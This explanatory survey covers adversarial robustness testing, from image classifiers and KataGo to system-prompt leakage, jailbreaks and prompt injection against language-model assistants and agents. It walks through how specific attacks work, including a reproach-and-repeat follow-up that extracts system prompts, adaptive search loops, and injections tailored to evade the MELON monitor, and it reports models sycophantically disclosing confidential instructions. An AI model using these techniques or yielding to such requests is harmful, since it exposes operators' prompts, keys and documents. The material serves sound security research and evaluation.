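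These checks still rely on researchers to attack their own defences thoroughly. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced a standard alternative, AutoAttack, which is a set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies a standard set of attacks so that readers can compare defences.

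One RobustBench entry from 2021 classified about 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and about 67% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Among ten leaderboard models Talluri compared in 2026, the highest robust accuracy was 71%. These robust accuracies are more trustworthy than those measured with a weak attack, but they are still upper limits on true robustness. Talluri also reports that a later attack, Margin Decomposition, outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

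### Other kinds of change and the easiest victims

The leaderboard figures above are for attacks that may change every pixel slightly. An attacker might instead make large changes to a few pixels, or limit the total change to the image. Talluri tested the same ten models against several such kinds of change. Robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower than the standard score on average across the kinds, and 23.5 points lower under whichever kind did the most damage. The paper's abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but in its results that gap is 11.2 points.

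Developers had trained the four models that Talluri examined in detail to resist small changes to every pixel. The most damaging kind of attack on these models instead limited the sum of all the changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels. The size of the drop in accuracy is less certain, because it depends on how much of each kind of change the tester allows, and there is no agreed way to make those limits equivalent. All ten models also classify the same small photographs. Still, the result shows that a robust accuracy applies only to the kind of change in its threat model.

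Even within one threat model, robust accuracy is an average over test images, and some images may fail after a much smaller change than others. To look for weak spots, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted some by giving wrong labels to 1% of the training photographs, which they called canaries. They mostly chose photographs they expected to be easy to push into another category. After training the network to resist attacks, they took the canaries whose wrong labels it had learned and searched for a small change to each that would make the network give the correct label.

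With one standard method of adversarial training, the search succeeded on 91.1% of those canaries. An ordinary attack of the same size succeeded on 36.8% of the photographs that the network classified correctly. Three training methods gave robust accuracies between about 50% and 53%, but the success rates on canaries ranged from 64% to 91%. Networks with similar average robustness can therefore differ greatly in their weak spots.

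The 91.1% and the 36.8% count different events, so the gap between them does not measure how much ordinary testing misses. An ordinary attack pushes a correct answer towards a wrong one, while the canary test pushes a memorised mistake back towards the correct answer, which may be easier. One of Jung and Szyller's comparisons suggests that this difference contributes to the gap. With a different training method, the two rates were about 26 points apart for carefully chosen canaries, and still about 13 points apart when both the photographs and the wrong labels were picked at random. Careful selection therefore accounts for only about half of the gap in that case.

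### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

Image classifiers might be fragile because they are not accurate enough, or because most of them never face an opponent in training. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, has neither weakness. It learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. An attacker can alter an image directly, but can only play legal moves against KataGo.

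Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. Their threat model let them run KataGo's neural network on any position but not access its weights. The attacking program started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against the full-strength program, so the researchers started with early, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose.

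Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

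More search made the ring attack less effective against KataGo, but the attack still won most games. Search is measured in visits, the number of look-ahead steps per move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the ring attack won 97% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attack won 72% of 50 games.

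The attacking program could beat KataGo, even though it played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents, much like a held-out score, did not reveal this weakness. A Go expert among the researchers learned to exploit it by studying the program's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its training games, 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the retrained program, even with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing as the original attack had taken, and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest against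 later versions:

| KataGo version | Ring attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | new version | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | new version | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | new version | 65,536 | 56% |

More search still made KataGo harder to beat. According to *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account from the research organisation FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. But Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in that version: it needlessly gives away two stones. An attacker that exploited this weakness won 91% of games at 512 visits and took 6% as much computing to train as KataGo.

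Tseng and colleagues next tried to train KataGo until no successful attacks remained. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained on. Yet the final attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing spent on the defended program. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to attack but had not made it safe.

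Another possible cause was KataGo's convolutional network. It processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. After further training, the ring attack still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The researchers now consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that plays only itself may never encounter a strategy it would not choose.

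Blocking any one known attack took much less computing than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a Go program might become fully robust if researchers found a way to generate many different attacks with less computing and trained the program against them.

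## How a follow-up message makes assistants reveal their system prompts

Two polite messages can be enough to get a chat assistant to reveal its system prompt, whereas fooling an image classifier takes a calculation over thousands of pixel values and beating KataGo took a specially trained program. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, measured how often this two-message attack worked on ten language models. Developers have since replaced all ten, so the percentages describe the systems of early 2024. The experiment is still useful because the researchers varied the parts of the attack separately.

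### Ten models and two messages

Agarwal and colleagues at Salesforce built a question-answering assistant and ran it on each model. The assistant received the user's message, two short documents relevant to the question, and instructions about content, style and tone. The documents came from news reports, stock-market articles, summaries of American bills and medical research. In each of the four domains, the researchers chose 200 documents and had GPT-4 write one question about each, which gave 800 conversations per model.

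Every conversation had two user messages. The first asked an ordinary question and added a request to print the rest of the assistant's input, supposedly for record-keeping. The second reproached the assistant for not having done so and repeated the request. The researchers counted a leak if a reply disclosed the instructions, the documents or both. The follow-up raised the average leakage rate from 17.7% to 86.2%:

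| Model | Leaks after first message | Leaks after second message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.6% | 99.9% |
| Command-XL | 10.2% | 98.0% |
| Command-R | 13.6% | 97.5% |
| Mixtral | 15.1% | 89.2% |
| Mistral | 18.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 19.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 | 22.6% | 96.1% |
| Claude 1.3 | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.4% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 28.7% | 43.2% |

The ten rows actually average 18.6% and 87.6%, slightly more than the published averages, but the difference does not affect the conclusion.

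Testing with only one message would have misled an operator choosing a model for its resistance to leaks. GPT-4 leaked least often after the first message, but after the second it leaked in nearly every conversation and tied for the highest rate. Gemini leaked most often after the first message and least often after the second.

Gemini's leak rate also varied widely between domains. After the second message, it leaked in 96.5% of conversations about news, 53.0% about finance, 20.5% about law and 3.0% about medicine. Google's interface stopped some of the replies, particularly in medicine, so part of this apparent resistance probably came from a filter around the model. A test that used only medical questions would have greatly underestimated how often Gemini leaked in the other domains.

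The table shows how often models in this basic setup disclosed text they had not been told to keep confidential. When Agarwal and colleagues added an instruction to treat the input as sensitive and refuse requests for it, GPT-4's leakage after the second message fell from 99.9% to 3.5%. The same instruction lowered Gemini's rate by only 2.2 percentage points and Command-R's by 7.5.

### What the reproach and the repetition contribute

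Agarwal and colleagues attribute the jump partly to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give way to a user even when the user is wrong. In earlier experiments, Philippe Laban and colleagues had found that models often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. To test the explanation, Agarwal and colleagues removed parts of the attack and ran each version in 200 conversations per model. The last column below is the mean of the ten models' rates:

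| Leak request in first message? | Second message | GPT-4 | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | reproach only | 0.5% | 22% |
| No | reproach and request | 46.0% | 61% |
| Yes | request only | 22.5% | 50% |
| Yes | reproach and request | 100% | 88% |

Complaining that the assistant had left something out, without requesting anything, almost never made GPT-4 leak its system prompt. Repeating the request after a failed first attempt worked in 22.5% of conversations, and adding the reproach raised this to 100%. Without the earlier attempt, the same message combining reproach and request worked only 46.0% of the time. One plausible reason is that the reproach is true after a failed request, so disclosing the prompt looks like correcting an oversight.

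Sycophancy does not explain every model's behaviour. Claude 2.1 leaked in 78.0% of conversations when the second message only repeated the request, and in 71.0% when it also included the reproach. Gemini's rate likewise fell from 53.0% to 43.0%.

Besides adding a reproach, the second message drops the real question that accompanied the leak request in the first. Models that did not leak after the first message often answered that question and ignored the leak request. The missing question may be why repeating the request without a reproach worked in about half of conversations, when the first attempt had worked in fewer than a fifth. Agarwal and colleagues did not try opening a conversation with only a leak request, so we can't tell from their results how much of the increase requires a second turn.

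### Counting leaks by comparing text

The researchers could not read 16,000 replies by hand, so they used a measure called ROUGE-L recall to detect leaks. It is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the confidential text and the reply, allowing gaps, divided by the number of words in the confidential text. They counted a reply as a leak if it scored at least 90%. For instructions of 60 words, the reply had to contain at least 54 of them in order.

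Agarwal and colleagues checked the rule against 200 replies they had labelled themselves. It caught every leak, but only 64% of the first replies it flagged were real leaks, compared with 96% of the flagged second replies. If the same proportions held in the full experiment, the true leakage rates would be about 11% after the first message and 83% after the second, and the follow-up's relative effect would be even larger than in the headline figures. These corrections are rough because the check covered only 100 replies to each message. The researchers write in an appendix that the rule's low precision on first replies probably makes it underestimate leakage, but false alarms make it overestimate leakage. GPT-4 was a worse judge than the rule, because it raised false alarms at the same rate on first replies and also missed about a fifth of the leaks.

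Text overlap can also fail to reflect the meaning of a reply. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. A false text that tells the assistant to refuse all three steps scores 84 out of 100 on a version of ROUGE-L that penalises extra words. An accurate restatement in different words and format scores 27. The recall version of ROUGE-L does not penalise extra words, so it would give the false text about 95% and count it as a leak, but it would miss the accurate restatement.

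### Why a quality score does not register the leak

The 800 questions that Agarwal and colleagues used could also serve as an ordinary held-out test. If an evaluator had sent GPT-4 only those questions and marked the answers, the score would not have reflected the 99.9% leakage rate. Like the insurer's 500 questions, these do not ask for the system prompt, and each conversation would have ended before a follow-up message. The evaluator would also have checked only whether each answer was correct, so a reply that answered the question and then printed the whole system prompt would still have received full marks.

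Fixing only one of these omissions would not be enough. Longer test conversations would not help if the later messages were ordinary questions about news or medicine. A grader that searched every reply for the system prompt would find little if nobody asked for it. Even if the evaluator had added the researchers' first message and searched the replies for leaks, GPT-4 would have passed 98.4% of the time.

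A quality score can also improve while leakage gets worse. Users generally want an assistant to follow instructions and supply anything it has left out, and the follow-up message exploits the assistant's habit of doing both. *Loose Lips* (2026) reports a related effect in conversations between AI agents that held private information. Instructions that pushed the agents to complete their tasks raised the average completeness of their work by 16.6% and leakage by 39.0%. An evaluator who measured only completeness would have recorded an improvement, although leakage was already rare and its absolute increase was only 0.009.

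Agarwal and colleagues measured leakage but not answer quality, so their results cannot show whether the models that leaked most also gave the best answers, or whether protecting the system prompt made the answers worse. A later study of defences measured both leakage and answer quality.

### Defences and their cost in answer quality

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven defences that an operator can add without access to a model's weights. Five change the input by adding worked examples, adding the confidentiality instruction, putting the user's message in a separate turn, placing it between two blocks of instructions, or tagging the parts of the input. The sixth requires replies in a fixed data format, and the seventh has another model rewrite each user message before it reaches the assistant.

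Rewriting almost eliminated leaks after the first message, because the rewriter kept the question and dropped the request. The second message contained only the reproach and the request, so the rewriter often passed on a paraphrase of it. Leakage after the second message was still about 50% on the seven closed models, whose weights are not public. The confidentiality instruction worked best against the second message, reducing the closed models' average leakage from 82.2% to 32.0%. The same instruction raised leakage on the three open models by 4.6 points. Tags slightly increased leakage in both groups.

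With all seven defences in place, leakage after the second message fell to 5.3% on closed models but was still 59.8% on open ones. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 no longer leaked, while Gemini and the two Command models each leaked in just under 10% of conversations. The researchers did not revise their attack messages to get around the defences. As with the image defences that failed under stronger attacks, 5.3% is therefore only a lower limit on the leakage a determined attacker could cause.

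Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested defences for both leakage and answer quality. They collected 50 system prompts written for real tasks and wrote about 100 ordinary questions for each. They also assembled 200 leak requests for each of three small open models. A language model then scored the replies from 1 to 10, both for how much of the system prompt they revealed and for how well they answered ordinary questions. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

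| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

PromptKeeper checks replies for leaks and suppresses any that appear to contain one. It also suppresses many replies that leak nothing, because good answers to open-ended questions vary more than its statistical test assumes. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the written system prompt with learned numbers meant to have the same effect on the model. This leaves no text to copy, but the numbers do not reproduce every rule in a complicated prompt, and answers get worse.

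Of the five defences, the confidentiality instruction has the highest answer quality but leaks the most, while SysVec leaks the least but has the lowest quality. AREA, which Yang, Zeng and colleagues designed, comes close to the best result on both, so the conflict between confidentiality and quality is avoidable on these tests. A language model assigned both scores, however, and a different judge might narrow or widen the gaps.

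When a language model chooses the next word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called attention, that determines how strongly that word affects the choice. In successful attacks, the attacker's message received much more attention than the confidentiality instruction, even for the first word of the reply. The underlying scores differed only slightly, but the model converts scores into weights with an exponential function, which can turn a small difference into a large one. Based on these observations, AREA adds a short series of trained numbers after the instruction to direct attention back to it.

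AREA's success does not prove that misplaced attention causes leaks, because its training also uses 20 example attacks to teach the model to refuse. Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested AREA against attackers who knew how it worked. Four types of request written to defeat it produced average leakage scores between 1.00 and 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. In a harder test, a program repeatedly revised its requests, and the researchers chose the best ones by comparing the replies with the true system prompt. After 90 rounds, the replies contained recognisable paraphrases of the prompt. A real attacker could not make that comparison, so the test shows how AREA might fail under an unusually well-informed attack.

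### Detecting a series of related messages

A filter that judges each message separately may miss an attack whose individual messages look harmless. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, developed AdvGuard to look for patterns across the messages of one user's session. It works in stages:

1. A small language model estimates the probability that the new message is a leak request, and AdvGuard blocks the message if the estimate exceeds 0.8.
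2. If the message passes, AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier message, provided that the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rewording the same request creates a growing cluster of linked messages.
3. Once a cluster contains 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether the total similarity within it is unusually high.
4. If it is, a neural network examines how the messages are linked and decides whether they look like an attack or ordinary repeated work, such as editing a document. AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session if it classifies the cluster as an attack.

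Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on a mix of ordinary questions and attacks from four published methods. It caught between 91% and 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. They also placed AdvGuard between two automated attack programs and four small open models. The programs recovered the system prompt as an unbroken passage in 74% to 98% of cases without a defence, and in 1% to 9% with AdvGuard.

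A two-message attack ends long before a cluster can reach 30 messages, so only the first stage can stop it. Nayan and colleagues tested that stage alone on leak requests from Agarwal and colleagues' collection. It caught 96.4% of them and wrongly flagged 0.09% of ordinary questions. This is a strong result against known wording, but on three sets of longer conversations, the first stage alone caught only 69% of attack messages.

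False alarms may be a bigger problem in real use than in these tests, where usually one message in ten was an attack. If only one in a thousand is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% means about 34 wrongly flagged messages for every attack. That rate comes from the set of ordinary messages on which AdvGuard did worst, and it raised no false alarms on several other sets.

Nayan and colleagues did not test AdvGuard against attackers designed to exploit knowledge of how it works. The two attack programs could adapt to replies, including refusals, but were not redesigned to avoid forming clusters. The researchers argue that the two ways they discuss of avoiding clusters, spreading messages across several accounts and varying the wording more widely, would make an attack slower and more expensive, but they tested neither. Their threat model also excludes attackers who work together from separate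 accounts. The low leakage rates therefore apply to attackers who respond to being blocked without knowing what triggered the block.

### Forty-one models and a weaker criterion

Newer models also describe their hidden instructions when an attacker asks in the right way, although it is harder to tell how accurate the descriptions are. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an attack program, JustAsk, and ran it on 41 commercial models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They counted the extraction as successful on all 41.

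JustAsk has 14 techniques that use a single message and 14 that use several. Some wrap the request in an unusual format, while others use flattery, claims of authority or a series of growing requests. For each technique s, the program calculates

r + c√(ln N / n)

where r is the technique's success rate so far, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of attempts and c is a constant, √2. The program tries the technique with the highest value next. A technique scores well if it has often succeeded or if the program has rarely tried it, so JustAsk repeats what works without neglecting the alternatives. It had up to 20 attempts per model. A direct request for the model to reflect on its own guidelines was enough for 33 of the 41, and the other eight needed several messages.

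The researchers did not have the true system prompts of most of these models, so they measured how consistent the extracted texts were with each other. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, both for two extractions made with the same technique and for extractions made with different techniques. They counted an extraction as successful if the average similarity was at least 0.7. The success rate was 100% at that threshold, but it falls to 73.2% at 0.8 and 46.3% at 0.85.

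Consistency is weaker evidence than a match with the true prompt, because a model can give the same wrong description every time. Zheng and colleagues found 11 models that named the wrong developer, and six of them never named the right one with any technique. A model may also describe habits it learned in training rather than a system prompt. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, where a model may have no operator's system prompt to reveal. Only 2% of the extracted texts were word for word. The researchers classified 68% as "weak semantic", meaning that the texts contained little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

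Some comparisons with known prompts support the method. JustAsk's version of the instructions for Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 with the text that its developer, xAI, publishes. In a controlled test, consistency also correlated closely with similarity to the true prompt. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that for models without a public prompt, the score measures agreement, not accuracy. The 41 successes are therefore best read as models that gave stable accounts of their instructions, some of which were demonstrably close to the truth.

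Zheng and colleagues also tested defences on four models whose system prompts they knew. Without a defence, the average similarity between the extracted and true prompts was 0.719. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it by 6.0%, to 0.676. Describing the known types of attack in the system prompt, with advice on how to respond, lowered it by 18.4%, to 0.587. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly increased the similarity.

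The 6.0% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's fall from 99.9% to 3.5% when Agarwal and colleagues added a similar instruction, because the two studies measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues counted replies that copied nearly all of the text, while Zheng and colleagues measured similarity of meaning, and even a general description of an assistant may score well on that measure. The attacks also differed, because JustAsk could change technique after a refusal. The results suggest that a confidentiality instruction can stop a model from copying its prompt in response to one fixed request, but does much less to stop an attacker from learning what the prompt contains.

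### Leaks from deployed products

Yang, Zeng and colleagues also attacked products that were already in use. They chose 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Alibaba's Tongyi, and sent leak requests collected from public security forums and repositories, ten times each. System prompts leaked from 81% to 93.5% of the applications, depending on the platform, and from 89% overall. The researchers asked developers to confirm the leaks where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of ten replies contained the same content and two reviewers agreed.

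One popular travel-planning application revealed its key for Amap, a mapping service. Anyone with the key could have used the service on the developer's account. About 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts had included an instruction against disclosure. Such instructions therefore often fail, but it is unclear how much they help, because Yang, Zeng and colleagues do not report how many of the applications that kept their prompts secret had one.

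Zheng and colleagues obtained the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by asking it to compare its prompt with those of its subagents, which handle parts of a task. Claude Code disclosed its own prompt immediately. The subagents refused at first, but revealed theirs after the researchers told Claude Code to use extraction techniques on them. For one subagent, the result had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had recovered from Claude Code's software package. The leak was genuine, but anyone who downloaded the package could already find the information there.

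### Whether a leaked system prompt matters

Developers and security specialists disagree about how serious these leaks are. Yang, Zeng and colleagues regard system prompts as valuable intellectual property, because a competitor can use one to copy an application. A prompt may also describe when an assistant refuses a request or uses a tool, which helps an attacker plan the next step. When the researchers reported their findings, Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid rewards. The other four platforms acknowledged the reports without assigning a severity.

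The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common security risks, instead advises in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or serve as a security control. OWASP recommends that developers keep passwords and keys out of the prompt. It also recommends that ordinary software check whether a user may see a restricted record, because an instruction in the prompt can fail. An attacker can also work out many of an assistant's rules by observing what it refuses, without seeing their exact wording. xAI's decision to publish Grok's system prompts fits this advice, since an operator cannot rely on the secrecy of a prompt it has published.

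The contents of the leaked prompts help settle part of the disagreement. Every prompt that Yang, Zeng and colleagues examined revealed how the application worked, which may matter commercially. Only 1.6% contained keys or other access details, and 2.9% contained developers' personal information. Following OWASP's advice would remove the most dangerous contents from these prompts, but a competitor could still copy the rest.

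Li and colleagues propose a way to measure the remaining security risk. They run a later attack with and without the extracted prompt, and count the increase in the attack's success rate as the harm done by the leak. A prompt that doesn't help later attacks may still be worth protecting for commercial reasons.

Confidential documents are harder to deal with, because an assistant needs them to answer questions. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 73% of the closed models' second replies disclosed the documents, whether or not they also disclosed the instructions. Yang, Zeng and colleagues found material from private documents in 4.7% of the leaked prompts. OWASP widened its category in the 2026 edition of its list, which it published on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The category is now called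 "hidden context exposure", and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that it covers any part of the input not meant for users. An operator that publishes its instructions still has good reason to test whether a follow-up message will reveal a document that the user has no right to see.

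## Fixed attack lists compared with attackers who adapt

A fixed attack set, such as a public collection of leak requests, has the same weakness as a held-out test. It estimates how often attacks like those in the set will work, but a real attacker can send something else.

A published list of attacks also becomes less useful over time, because developers can train a model on those attacks or adjust a filter until it catches them all. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence that has learned known attacks may still be of little use, because attackers look for ones it has not learned. They found that defences that stopped nearly all the attacks on public lists were often among the easiest to break with new ones.

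Even a list that nobody has trained on may contain the wrong attacks for a particular system. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) collected jailbreaks that had beaten a defended version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They replayed each one once against Llama 3.1 8B behind the same defence, and 7% worked.

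Attacks written for the system under test can succeed far more often than existing ones. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing prompt injection succeeded against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the agent's tasks and tested them on tasks they had held out. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-out tasks, so that rate does not come from tuning the attack to particular tasks.

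### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They describe most adaptive attacks as one loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score each by how close the target's response comes to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising.
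4. Update the method of proposing attacks in light of the scores, and repeat.

Suppose a tester sends the insurer's assistant ten differently worded requests for its system prompt. The assistant refuses nine but hints at one of its rules in reply to the tenth. The tester then writes ten variations on that tenth request.

The loop takes four forms. One is a gradient attack, which uses the target's weights to calculate which replacement words would make the forbidden reply more likely, much as an image attack calculates changes to pixels. It is less reliable on text than on images because a word cannot change by a small amount. The researchers used it against only one defence.

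In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes an attack, receives the reply and its score, and tries again, for five rounds. After many sessions, training adjusts the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The researchers also gave this model the section of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works.

A search attack keeps a pool of past attempts instead of updating the attacking model's weights. At each step, the model receives some of these attempts with their results and writes new variations. Another model grades each result from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no grade would not show which failed attempts came close.

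Human attackers carry out the same four steps themselves.

### Twelve defences

Most of the 12 defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of them, much as earlier researchers had done with image defences. The main exception was PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions, against which the search attack succeeded 71% of the time.

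Knowing how a defence works could make an attack stronger. The defence MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from injected text. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without this information. Given a full description of MELON, it produced instructions that applied only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

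Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that help the model tell the user's request from outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent reads messages and files that may contain injections. AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed template, and its success rate was as low as 1%. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The detailed results show where the low figure came from:

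| Model | Defence | Fixed template | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | none | 5% | 96% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | spotlighting | 1% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | prompt sandwiching | 4% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 0% | 75% |
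| GPT-5 Mini | spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | prompt sandwiching | 0% | 69% |

MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 defences, is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. The training cut the template's success rate from 35% to 5%, but cut the search attack's only from 100% to 96%. The 1% is therefore mostly due to this training and not to spotlighting, which made almost no difference on Gemini.

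The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, so a test with it could not have shown whether spotlighting helped. The search attack suggests that it did, because the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences add no robustness, but these results are an exception. They expect that an attack with a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini.

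Nasr and colleagues' 12 defences do not include systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside text. They left out such systems because injected text could not have changed the plan in most of their tests. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, attacked CaMeL with an adaptive program and found it the most effective of ten defences. On four of the five models they tested, CaMeL also reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks more than any other defence.

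Ordinary software can also enforce a rule that a model might break. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack program that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract embedded secrets. The program eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works better for a password than for a confidential rule, because a model can paraphrase the rule.

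### Human attackers

Li, Han and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a year before Nasr and colleagues, that good results against standard attack programs could be misleading. They tested four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. RR and CYGNET alter the model's internal activity to block harmful output. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to that activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

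Experienced red-teamers chatted with each defended model for up to 30 minutes per request. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started again from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both accepted it. The researchers compared the results with six automated attacks, counting a request as broken if any of the six succeeded:

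| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 70.4% |

CYGNET's 0% comes from its developers' own tests, which may have used a different system prompt, so its two figures are not directly comparable.

Each automated attack in the table used a single message, while about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. On the other hand, two of the attack programs could read the model's weights, which the red-teamers could not. Some of the programs also revised their attacks, so the table does not compare fixed attacks with adaptive ones.

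A later result suggests that automated attacks can score higher than these programs did. RR is a form of Circuit Breakers, another of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. They adapted a reinforcement-learning attack to Circuit Breakers, and it succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants planted text in data that an agent would read, then watched the agent's reasoning and actions. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place. Together, they beat all 40 challenges.

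Human participants and the search attack both targeted 29 combinations of model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search attack succeeded on 69%, with up to 800 queries for each. This compares many people with a single run of the search attack. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

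The contest also shows that it matters a lot whether an ASR is counted per submission or per challenge. At most 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded on any of the models, but participants beat every MELON challenge. Someone who saw only the per-submission rate might have judged MELON safe.

Programs can do better than people at finding many different failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods with the same budget on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. Its adaptive search found 47 confirmed failures, compared with 18 for fixed templates and 12 for human experts.

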